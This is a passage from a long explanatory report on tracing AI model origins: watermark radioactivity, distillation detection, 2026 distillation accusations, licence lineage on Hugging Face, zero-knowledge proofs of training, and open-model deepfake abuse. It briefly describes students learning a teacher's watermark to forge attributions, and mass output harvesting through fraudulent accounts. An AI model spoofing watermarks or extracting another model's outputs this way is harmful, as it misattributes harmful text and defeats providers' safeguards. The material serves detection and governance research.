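A model trained on another model's watermarked answers can pick up the watermark, just as it can from a data owner's marked text. Sander and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, call this radioactivity. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens, using a watermark that favoured a quarter of the vocabulary at each step. They then fine-tuned a first-generation Llama model on mixtures containing 0% to 100% watermarked text.

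The ordinary watermark detector works badly on the student's writing. In this watermark, the secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which words are favoured, so the student can learn the preference only for token pairs that occurred in its training data. After any other pair, it chooses favoured words no more often than chance. A tester who has the student's weights can instead feed it watermarked text from the teacher and record which token it predicts at each position. This concentrates the test on contexts where the student may have learned the preference.

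The remaining signal can be tiny, so the test needs many predictions. Suppose a student predicts favoured tokens 25.5% of the time instead of 25%. In 1,000 predictions, that is 255 instead of 250, which would happen by chance more than a third of the time. In 225,000 predictions, the number the researchers used, it gives:

z = (57,375 − 56,250) / √(225,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 5.5

The p-value is about 0.00000002. The results depended on what the tester had and on how much of the fine-tuning data carried the mark:

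| Access to the student | Copies of the teacher's answers used in training? | Watermarked share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Queries only | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weights | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Queries only | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The query test can falsely implicate a model if it counts phrases repeated from the prompt, because the tester's prompts contain watermarked text and any model may repeat parts of them. When Sander and colleagues counted these repetitions, the average p-value for student models that had not been trained on watermarked text was below 10⁻³⁰. When they excluded the repetitions, it was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

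The trace also depends on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses. With students trained entirely on marked text, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ for one token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two and only 0.04 for four. Scott Aaronson's method showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning a student again on human-written text raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which weakened the evidence but didn't remove it.

Some developers have designed watermarks to survive distillation. Sander and colleagues examined one from 2023 and found that its p-values didn't match its real false positive rate. It also performed poorly when the tester had no copies of the student model's training text.

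A student model can learn to produce its teacher's watermark, according to *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Someone could use such a student to write harmful text that the detector attributes to the teacher.

None of this helps with outputs that the provider didn't mark. Where the mark is optional, as it is for OpenAI's API customers, someone collecting answers for distillation would have no reason to turn it on.

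### Choosing among possible teachers

For unmarked text, the most developed method compares the student with an earlier version of itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure how much better the later version predicts them:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the later version

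Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers fell from 1.3 to 0.9 between the two versions, and the loss on teacher B's answers fell from 0.8 to 0.7. A is the more likely teacher because it has the higher score, 0.4 against 0.1. The later version still predicts B's answers better, perhaps because B writes more simply.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned small student models, each on up to about 1,000 answers from one of three teacher models. For each of the 19 students that improved, they tried to identify the teacher from four candidates. The method was right all 19 times. Using only the fine-tuned student's loss gave the right answer twice, which is worse than guessing. In one experiment, the correct teacher already ranked first after the student had trained on 32 answers.

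The method also correctly chose DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, from ten candidates for each of seven published models whose developers had used its data. But R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and when the researchers kept only the final answers, the method got none of the seven right. Many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning or none at all, so the method is likely to be least reliable for the teacher models whose owners complain most about distillation.

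Picking the best match assumes that the real teacher is among the candidates. To find out whether any candidate is the teacher, Rawat and colleagues measure the gap between the two highest scores. They report distillation only if the gap is significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of prompts and both sets point to the same teacher. To check for false alarms, they removed the real teacher from the candidates:

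| How they set the threshold | Teachers detected | False alarms with the teacher removed |
|---|---|---|
| Using other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Without any student of the teacher in question | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Published models, using other students of R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

All six misses in the first row were students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning in the same way. The five false alarms occurred because the size of the gap varies so much between teachers. A company that suspects a rival of training on its model's outputs could reduce the risk of false alarms by distilling its own model into a few test students and using them to set the threshold.

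The tester needs token probabilities from both versions of the student, but only ordinary answers from the candidate teachers. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs the student's weights but no earlier version. Rawat and colleagues describe it as a method for image classifiers and image generators, so it doesn't remove the need for an earlier version when testing language models.

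### Tentative findings about well-known models

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to models whose teachers are unknown. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, DeepSeek-R1 was clearly the best match. The dates fit, because R1 came out between QwQ's preview and final versions. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top among the possible teachers. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work.

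A second test used characters outside the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Both o1 and its successor o3 produce unusually many of them, and their students seem to do the same. The researchers replaced these characters in o1's answers with plain codes and measured how much the change raised a student's loss relative to its earlier version. The increase was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students they had trained on o1's answers, at most 0.037 for nine control models, and 0.94 for R1.

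Three of the nine controls, all from Google's Gemma 3 family, still showed statistically significant increases. A tester relying on p-values alone would have flagged all three. The researchers regard the test as a clue that needs support from other evidence.

The results for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models show how such findings can mislead. DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, which could mean that OpenAI distilled these Chinese models, but could also plausibly mean that they and gpt-oss all learned from o1. OpenAI had also released no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a much older model with a very different design. They call the conclusion highly uncertain.

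### What a provider's logs can show

A provider can look for distillation in its own records of who sent which prompts, without first examining the student model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

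A single prompt asking for expert data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times. It linked the accounts to companies through internet addresses, request metadata and information from other firms. In DeepSeek's case, it says that accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and that metadata led to specific researchers. Some prompts from these accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be useful for training a reasoning model. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

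These are good reasons to suspect distillation, but the post describes the evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check who ran the accounts. Even complete logs would prove only that someone collected the answers. A company might collect them to compare products, or intend to train on them and then discard them. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1% of MiniMax's total, but Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 100,000 instructions with answers.

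A provider could get stronger evidence if the suspect releases its weights. Sander and colleagues report that membership inference can give a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰ without a watermark if the tester knows exactly which of the provider's answers were in the training data. The provider's logs could supply those answers.

For a fair comparison, the provider could generate two answers to each suspicious prompt, send one at random and keep the other, much as a data owner draws a canary at random. If the student later assigned a higher probability to the sent answer than to the kept one for 5,300 of 10,000 prompts, the p-value would be about one in a billion. This would link the student to the logged answers, although a reseller might have collected them and passed them on. Anthropic's post reports no test on the accused companies' models.

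### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

OpenAI had made similar claims in a memo to a US House committee on competition with China, 11 days before Anthropic made its own. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the memo by 23 February, Liu (2026) reported in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*. None of the three companies Anthropic accused had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

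Critics accused the American developers of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* pointed out that these developers are themselves widely accused of training on other people's work without permission. That affects how much sympathy they deserve, but not whether their claims about the Chinese firms are true.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had found. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate,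 but complains of fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

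Anthropic published new figures the same month and raised the number of accused labs to seven. EconoTimes gives totals for five of them, from which the daily averages follow:

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
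| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The averages aren't a reliable ranking, because a period of two or three weeks may capture a short burst of activity. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

EconoTimes notes that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI industry. To estimate that, someone would have to compare models trained with and without the collected answers. Just Security, a law and policy site, nonetheless considered it clear after the February claims that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Anthropic says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to argue for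 controls on chip exports.

Providers can also make distillation harder without proving who has done it. In October, Anthropic reported early results suggesting that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99% while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

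## Do public records show where open models come from and what terms they carry?

Comparing weights, answers or access logs can help when developers don't disclose what a model was built from. For open-weight models, it is usually simpler to check the model's Hugging Face page first, where the uploader can state what they built it from and what others may do with it.

### What a model's page records

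A Hugging Face repository holds a model's files and its model card. The card starts with a block of machine-readable fields. The base-model field names the parent model, the licence field names the terms, and a tag can show how the uploader made the model, for example by fine-tuning or quantization. Some repositories also contain the full licence text. The uploader supplies all of this information and can omit any of it.

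Suppose a company releases a model under a licence that bans military use. A developer fine-tunes it and lists the parent model and the same licence on the new model's page. Someone else quantizes the fine-tuned version and uploads it without listing a parent or a licence. This third model keeps most of the original's abilities, but users can't learn from its page where it came from or that the original licence bans military use.

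Even a correct base-model field records only where the weights came from. Adhikesaven and colleagues built an AI agent, ModSleuth, that reads the official papers, model cards and code for a release, then repeats the search for each model and dataset it finds there. For four well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. One chain led from the open language model SmolLM3, through its mathematics data, to a classifier trained with the help of Llama. Llama's licence might therefore be relevant to SmolLM3, even though Llama is not its base model.

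ModSleuth also found discrepancies between papers and code, and names such as "Olmo 3 32B" that could refer to more than one release. The 1,060 dependencies are a minimum, because the agent can find only what someone has disclosed. A model may have few recorded dependencies because its developer disclosed less.

Cisco has started a public catalogue that checks the stated parents of models against its own weight comparisons and VAIL's behavioural tests. It covers almost 900 models, or about 0.04% of the two million on Hugging Face.

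### Following restrictions from model to model

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of these records, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They wanted to know how long a ban on harmful uses stays visible as people build on a model. In October 2025 they collected the public pages of 2,142,823 model repositories, excluding those with restricted access, and extracted 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent.

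Their program took these links from the base-model fields and tags, then from the text of model cards and from names. To check it, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 read 417 repositories. About 94% of the program's links matched GPT-5's, and the program found about 94% of GPT-5's links. Where GPT-5 found no parent, the program agreed in only 69% of cases, so the study probably assigns some models a parent they don't have.

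A second program searched the licences for bans on uses such as surveillance, malware or weapons. A person and GPT-5 had labelled 200 common licences, 89 of which had such bans. The program found 81 of those and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 111.

Xu and colleagues found 1,916 models that had a ban of this kind and no recorded parent. They treated these as sources and followed their descendants for up to ten steps, which gave 133,812 models. The share of descendants that still showed a ban fell by half every 1.31 steps:

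share still showing a ban = 0.5^(steps / 1.31)

The fitted curve gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three, and it matches the measured shares closely (R² = 0.98). The decline was broadly similar for descendants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. A descendant drops out of this count if its uploader left the licence blank or replaced it with a permissive one, such as the MIT licence.

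Merging may add to the second problem. Among 3,304 merged models with at least one restricted parent, 6.6% had a permissive licence when the parents' terms differed, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. The difference is small, and Xu and colleagues can't rule out that it is due to the models' age.

### Which models an outsider can audit

The same study asks separately whether the public record is good enough to work out a model's terms. Each model first gets one of three labels. It is restrictive if its licence bans harmful uses, permissive if it has a recognised permissive licence, and unknown otherwise. Together with the labels of its ancestors, this determines one of four audit states:

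| Audit state | What the record contains | Auditable? |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | The model's terms are known, with no gap or unresolved conflict among its ancestors | Yes |
| Inconsistent | The model has a permissive licence, but an ancestor has an OpenRAIL licence, whose bans pass to derivatives | Yes |
| Undecidable–Missing | The model's own terms are unknown | No |
| Undecidable–Ambiguous | The model's terms are known but an ancestor's are not, or it merges parents with conflicting terms and the record doesn't resolve the conflict | No |

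The share of models that are auditable does not necessarily rise or fall with the share that still show a ban. If an uploader wrongly replaces a model's OpenRAIL licence with a permissive one, the model no longer shows the ban, but it is auditable because an outsider can see the contradiction. A model that still shows a ban is not auditable if the terms of one of its ancestors are missing.

All the source models are auditable by definition. The auditable share was 38% after one step, rose above 50% at times in steps two to four, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. The share can rise because each step covers a different group of models.

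Xu and colleagues define a "governance horizon" as the first step at which the auditable share is 20% or less, which here is step seven. The horizon stays at step seven with a 10% threshold and moves to step six with a 30% threshold. With a 40% threshold it is step one, because 62% of the direct derivatives already cannot be audited. The early steps also contain the most models, so a platform that wanted to improve its records would gain more by working on the direct derivatives of restricted models than on the rare seventh-generation ones.

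### The comparison with Python packages

Xu and colleagues checked whether restrictions also fade in the same way on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers publish reusable code. Each package comes with a machine-readable list of the other packages it needs. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms, and scored the licences of the packages that depend on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL).

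The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to step five. The average of 0.78 at step six comes from only 80 packages. Xu and colleagues conclude that the steady loss on Hugging Face is specific to how people derive open models, rather than a general feature of open ecosystems.

The comparison gives this conclusion limited support. The first drop on PyPI was about as steep as the drop for models. The study also excluded packages with no identifiable licence, whereas missing licences are the main reason that models become impossible to audit. And a fine-tuned model contains altered copies of its parent's weights, while a package that depends on another usually just calls its code, so its programmer may have good reasons to choose a different licence.

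### What a platform could require

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that a platform might apply to models with unknown terms. Under the first, a model inherits the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits terms only if its ancestors' terms agree. These two rules gave nearly the same results. The third requires every model to have stated terms and treats a model with nothing to inherit as restrictive. The table shows the average horizon over 500 simulations.

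| Share of unknown models covered | Inherit the strictest terms | Require stated terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 |

Partial enforcement achieves little because one gap makes everything below it ambiguous. If all seven derivatives in a chain lacked terms and the platform fixed each with 75% probability, it would fix the whole chain only 13% of the time (0.75⁷). At 75%, the horizon also ranged from seven or eight steps to more than 30, depending on which models the platform fixed.

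An inheritance rule also has no effect on a lineage in which nobody has stated any terms. Suppose someone merges a Llama derivative with a model whose page names neither a parent nor a licence. The second model has nothing to inherit, so its terms stay unknown and the merged model's terms stay ambiguous, however strictly the platform enforces the rule. Requiring stated terms removes this obstacle, which explains most of the difference between the two columns.

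However, the third rule fills the gap by assuming a restriction that the model's author may never have chosen, so the completed record may be inaccurate. Real uploaders would also have to choose a licence themselves, and the audits of training datasets found that they often choose the wrong one.

### Does missing metadata mean that governance has failed?

Xu and colleagues argue that governance based on disclosure can't reach models far down a lineage. But, as they acknowledge, a restriction still applies if someone fails to copy it. A licensor that finds a company using a derivative can still rely on the original terms. They also didn't check whether anyone had broken a restriction.

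A careful reader could easily settle some of the cases the study counts as undecidable. If a quantized copy of a Llama model has an empty licence field but names its parent, the reader can find the terms on the parent's page. The study still classes the copy as missing, because its own licence is unknown. The "unknown" label also covers clear licences that fit neither of the other two labels, such as one that forbids commercial use but doesn't ban particular harms.

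Other features of the study make the records look better than they are. If an uploader doesn't disclose a derivative's parent, the derivative never appears among the parent's descendants, so the count omits the worst-documented cases. The "inconsistent" state applies only to OpenRAIL licences, so a model that replaced Llama's terms with the MIT licence could count as decidable, although its page would mislead anyone who relied on it.

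The audit is good evidence that outsiders can't check the terms of most derivatives from their pages alone. More effort can help in some cases. Following links back to parent models will recover many terms, and comparing weights can suggest a parent that nobody has named, but this takes time for each model. Casper and colleagues also note that open models often pass through many developers in different jurisdictions, which makes it harder to settle who is responsible for a harm.

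### Signed files and bills of materials

Xu and colleagues want governance information to stay attached to the model. They suggest cryptographic records of licences, signatures embedded in the weights, and a platform-run register of which models derive from which, but they consider these techniques immature.

A signed model works much like a signed photograph, with a manifest that lists a hash of every file in the release. Anyone who downloads the model from another site can detect tampering by checking whether their files exactly match the developer's release. The signed manifest doesn't show how the developer made the model.

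Whoever makes a derivative has to sign a new manifest, which can include the parent's hash. The resulting chain of manifests leads back to the original and gives the licence terms at each step. But including the hash doesn't prove that the model came from that parent. For a simple quantization or merge, someone with the parent's weights can often check by repeating the operation and comparing the files. To check a fine-tuned model, they would also need the training data and settings. A person who wants to hide a model's origin can publish it without a manifest or sign it as an original.

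A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. For a model, it can include the base model, the datasets, the training software, and the licence and version of each. If a rights holder forces the withdrawal of a dataset, as happened with Books3, a company with such lists can quickly search for every model it trained on that dataset, although developers can list only the components they know about.

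### What a proof of training establishes

A signature shows only who made a statement about a model's training, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of training is meant to show that the statement is true. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines such a proof as one that lets a developer prove it correctly trained a particular model on a particular dataset without revealing anything else about either. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has practically no chance of doing so.

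The developer, or prover, first makes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and the finished weights. A commitment is a short string computed from the data, much like a hash. The prover can't then change the data without being caught, but can prove facts about it while keeping it secret. The training procedure has to be public, because the verifier must know which calculation to check. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this procedure is often a trade secret.

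Consider a model with a single weight, 2, that predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by the weight. For a training example with *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, it predicts 6, which is 1 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, a standard training step gives:

new weight = 2 − 0.1 × 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 1.4

The prover commits to the example, the old weight and the new one, and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy this equation. A proof for a real network has to cover every intermediate value in the same way, for every layer and training step. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the prover first has to convert the fractions.

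Checking each of these calculations would take the verifier about as long as the training. The sumcheck protocol avoids this for long sums, which make up most of a neural network's work. Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 1, 4, 2 and 6 and claims that they add up to 13. This formula gives the four numbers when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = 1 + *a* + 3*b* + *ab*

The check takes two rounds:

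1. The prover adds *f*(*a*, 0) and *f*(*a*, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 3*a*. The verifier tries *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, gets 5 + 8 = 13 and is satisfied. It then picks a random value, say *a* = 10, for which the formula gives 35.
2. The prover sends *f*(10, *b*) = 11 + 13*b*. The verifier tries *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 and gets 11 + 24 = 35, as expected. It picks another random value, say *b* = 7, and gets 102.

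Finally, the verifier uses the commitment to check that *f*(10, 7) is 102. A prover who claimed a total of 14 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the lie would survive a round only if the verifier's random number fell exactly where they cross. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws that number from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, so the risk is negligible. Each extra round doubles the number of terms that can be checked, so 20 rounds are enough for a sum of about a million terms.

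For functions that aren't simple sums and products, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct values.

Training has many steps, and separate proofs for all of them would soon become unwieldy. In Kaizen, the system in the 2024 paper, each new proof also confirms that the previous step had a valid proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that the last proof then covers the whole run and is no larger than the first.

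### The largest proofs so far

An early system by Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, covered only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Liao and colleagues have since produced a proof of a training step for Meta's OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list no system that proves training updates for a larger model. The figures for Kaizen come from a comparison by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*.

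| System | What it proved | Preparing commitments | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | about an hour | under 10 minutes | about 30 s |
| Kaizen | One step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters | 218 s | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| Liao and colleagues | One step for OPT-13B | 554 s | 249 s | 3.7 s |

The OPT-13B result is for one step on one training example, using a single NVIDIA A100 chip. The step changed only a small adapter and left the 13 billion original weights unchanged. At the same speed, a modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 such steps would take 69 hours to prove, or more than nine days if the prover had to repeat all the commitments at each step. Real runs normally use many examples per step, and pre-training changes every weight.

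The published costs of proving complete training runs are for much smaller models. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which introduced ZKAudit, estimates the cost of proving training on entire datasets for small image classifiers and recommender systems. Its audit totals include $108 and $8,456. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim to combine the proofs for a whole fine-tuning run into one certificate, at 17 to 31 seconds per step. They also tie the proof to a manifest of data sources and licences, which would let a verifier check a bill of materials. But Xia and colleagues found no model size in that paper's results, so the claim can't be compared with the others.

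Proving a step takes roughly a thousand times longer than carrying it out. AI chips are fast because they multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, whereas many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for all the intermediate values. For one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values took up about 2.9 terabytes in total, and they fitted on one chip only because the program handled the layers one at a time.

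### Cheaper checks

An auditor who is allowed to see the data can repeat the training to check it. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so even a faithful repetition may not give exactly the same weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) removes these differences and reports about six seconds per step for training and auditing an image classifier of the type used to test Kaizen. The auditor needs enough computing power to repeat the run, and the developer must trust the auditor with its data.

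Trusted hardware is another option. A protected area of a chip runs the training program and signs a statement identifying that program. This is much faster than a mathematical proof, but Xia and colleagues note that the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. As with Nikon's camera, the signature is also of little use if someone can get the device to sign the wrong thing.

In Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, the developer proves what loss a finished model has on test texts, rather than proving the training itself. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, however long the training lasted. They added up the times for separate parts of the calculation, tested on artificial data, rather than timing one complete proof.

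Despite its name, a zkLLMPoT certificate doesn't show how a model was trained, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee of provenance. They suggest using the model's proved loss on a text as a sign that the model has memorised that text. The proof would rule out a misreported loss, but an unusually low loss could still have other causes, as in any membership inference test.

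### Facts that no proof of training can express

A proof of training starts from the data the developer committed to, so it can't show who wrote a text, whether the developer had permission to use it or whether another model generated it. If a company collected answers from Claude through false accounts and fine-tuned a model on them, it could still produce a valid proof. Likewise, if a manifest lists the wrong licence, committing to it doesn't correct the error.

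A claim that a developer left something out of the training data needs a precise definition of that thing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how ZKAudit lets an auditor ask further questions about the committed dataset after the developer has proved the training. The novelist could ask whether it contains certain sentences from her book, and the developer could prove the answer without showing her any other text. But a search for exact sentences would miss a translation or a close paraphrase. Someone would have to write a rule for recognising those before anyone could prove that the data contained none.

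The starting weights matter as much as the data. A developer could fine-tune another company's model and truthfully prove the fine-tuning. To rule this out, the proof must start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a published number. Huawei could in principle answer the accusation about Pangu this way, if it had kept the necessary records, but proving Pangu's whole pre-training would be far beyond any proof system whose computing requirements have been published.

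## Can anyone see who uses an open model, or withdraw a harmful one?

Licences and proofs of training concern how a developer made a model, and neither shows who runs it afterwards. If a company hosts the model, every request passes through its servers, so it can keep accounts, payment details and logs. Casper and colleagues note that the company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a computer with no internet connection, and nobody else gets a record of what they do.

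A company that hosts a model has the means to stop misuse, but it still has to use them. In late December 2025, many people used the image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's hosted model, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate of 3 million in 11 days, an average of more than 11,000 an hour. An average can't exceed the peak, so the two estimates must differ in what they count or how. xAI's logs might be enough to resolve the difference, but outsiders don't have them.

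### What downloads show

The best public evidence of open models' use is the number of downloads from Hugging Face. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) published the site's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The data cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up more than half of all models but only 2.4% of downloads.

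Developers' shares of model downloads have shifted greatly. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Individual users and online groups then gained share, especially after the release of Stable Diffusion. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats had over 22%.

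Download counts don't show how many people use a model or how often they use it. The history counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one download, while an automated test that fetches a fresh copy every day for a year adds 365, even if nobody ever reads an answer. One real example is vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically fetches a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code.

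To reduce this distortion, Longpre and colleagues' main analysis counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This removes much of the automated traffic to old models, but also any real use of them. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. The general pattern of falling and then rising concentration remains, but older models dominate when there is no limit.

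Download shares also depend on who gets credit for a modified model. A download of a quantized Qwen model could count towards Alibaba or towards the volunteer who quantized it. This may help explain why Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share over a year at 41%, compared with 17.1% in the download history, although the periods also differ. Longpre and colleagues credit the original developer in some of their analyses. If a merged model lists several parents, they follow only the first.

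Even a simple statistic can become inaccurate as people repeat it. Hugging Face reports that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of downloads. In the download history, however, 2,875 models account for that share, which the researchers selected by taking the top 200 from each of 265 weeks.

### Other signs of use

Counting derivatives shows how many people have built on a model. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, and over 200,000 models including everything tagged Qwen. These numbers depend on what uploaders disclose, and many derivatives may have no users other than their creators.

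Services that run open models for customers can count requests. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, publishes rankings based on these counts. Longpre and colleagues decided against using the rankings because OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users, and its figures are skewed towards models that customers can't easily reach elsewhere.

Published content can show what people do with models they run at home. Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts from early 2026 on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual images of people they name or show. They identified 24,105 such images and videos, then used a commercial detector, Hive, to infer which models had made them. Hive attributed about 42% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open model from Alibaba.

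These shares are only as reliable as the detector. The researchers attributed each image to the model Hive ranked highest, and each video by a majority vote over five frames. They didn't measure how often these attributions were right. The tests on unfamiliar generators showed that a classifier can assign a picture to the wrong source with high confidence.

| Evidence | What it counts | What it misses |
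|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Copies fetched from one platform | Later copies, and how often people run them |
| Derivatives | Models whose uploaders name a parent | Undisclosed and private derivatives |
| Hosted traffic | Requests through one service | Models that people run themselves |
| Published content | Output that people post | Output that they keep or share privately |

### Models made to imitate real people

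Sexual images of real people are the best-documented harm from open models. Some of the tools used to make them are adapters for image generators. An adapter trained on photographs of one person lets anyone who downloads it generate new pictures of that person.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted these tools on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image and video models. By the end of 2024, 34,439 models on the site had the tag "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Some of the models imitated people who weren't famous, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

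The count covers models of real people, whether or not anyone used them to make sexual images. About 14.5% had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had explicit tags. Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people on its site but did not clearly ban models that could produce them if the example images were harmless. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled more than 15,000 Stable Diffusion and Flux models by hand, including some from Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 imitated identifiable people, and 96% of these showed women.

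Kamachee and colleagues found a similar concentration in video. They searched for ten families of open video models on Civitai and on a site that archives its content. Wan accounted for 62% of the results for sexual models and 41% of the other results. The searches covered sexual content in general, which the researchers assumed was a reasonable guide to non-consensual content.

The 4chan study suggests that private individuals are now common targets too. They appeared in 55.8% of the images and videos, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of this difference may come from the choice of site, because a marketplace in the earlier research allowed only celebrities as targets. The program that separated celebrities from others correctly classified only 88 of 100 test images.

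Almost all the sexual adapters for specific people that 4chan users shared were for female celebrities. But general image and video models can now work from a single photograph, so deleting every celebrity adapter would do little to protect someone whose classmate misuses a general model.

### What the sites removed and what came back

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models that imitate real people, including those with harmless example images. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws.

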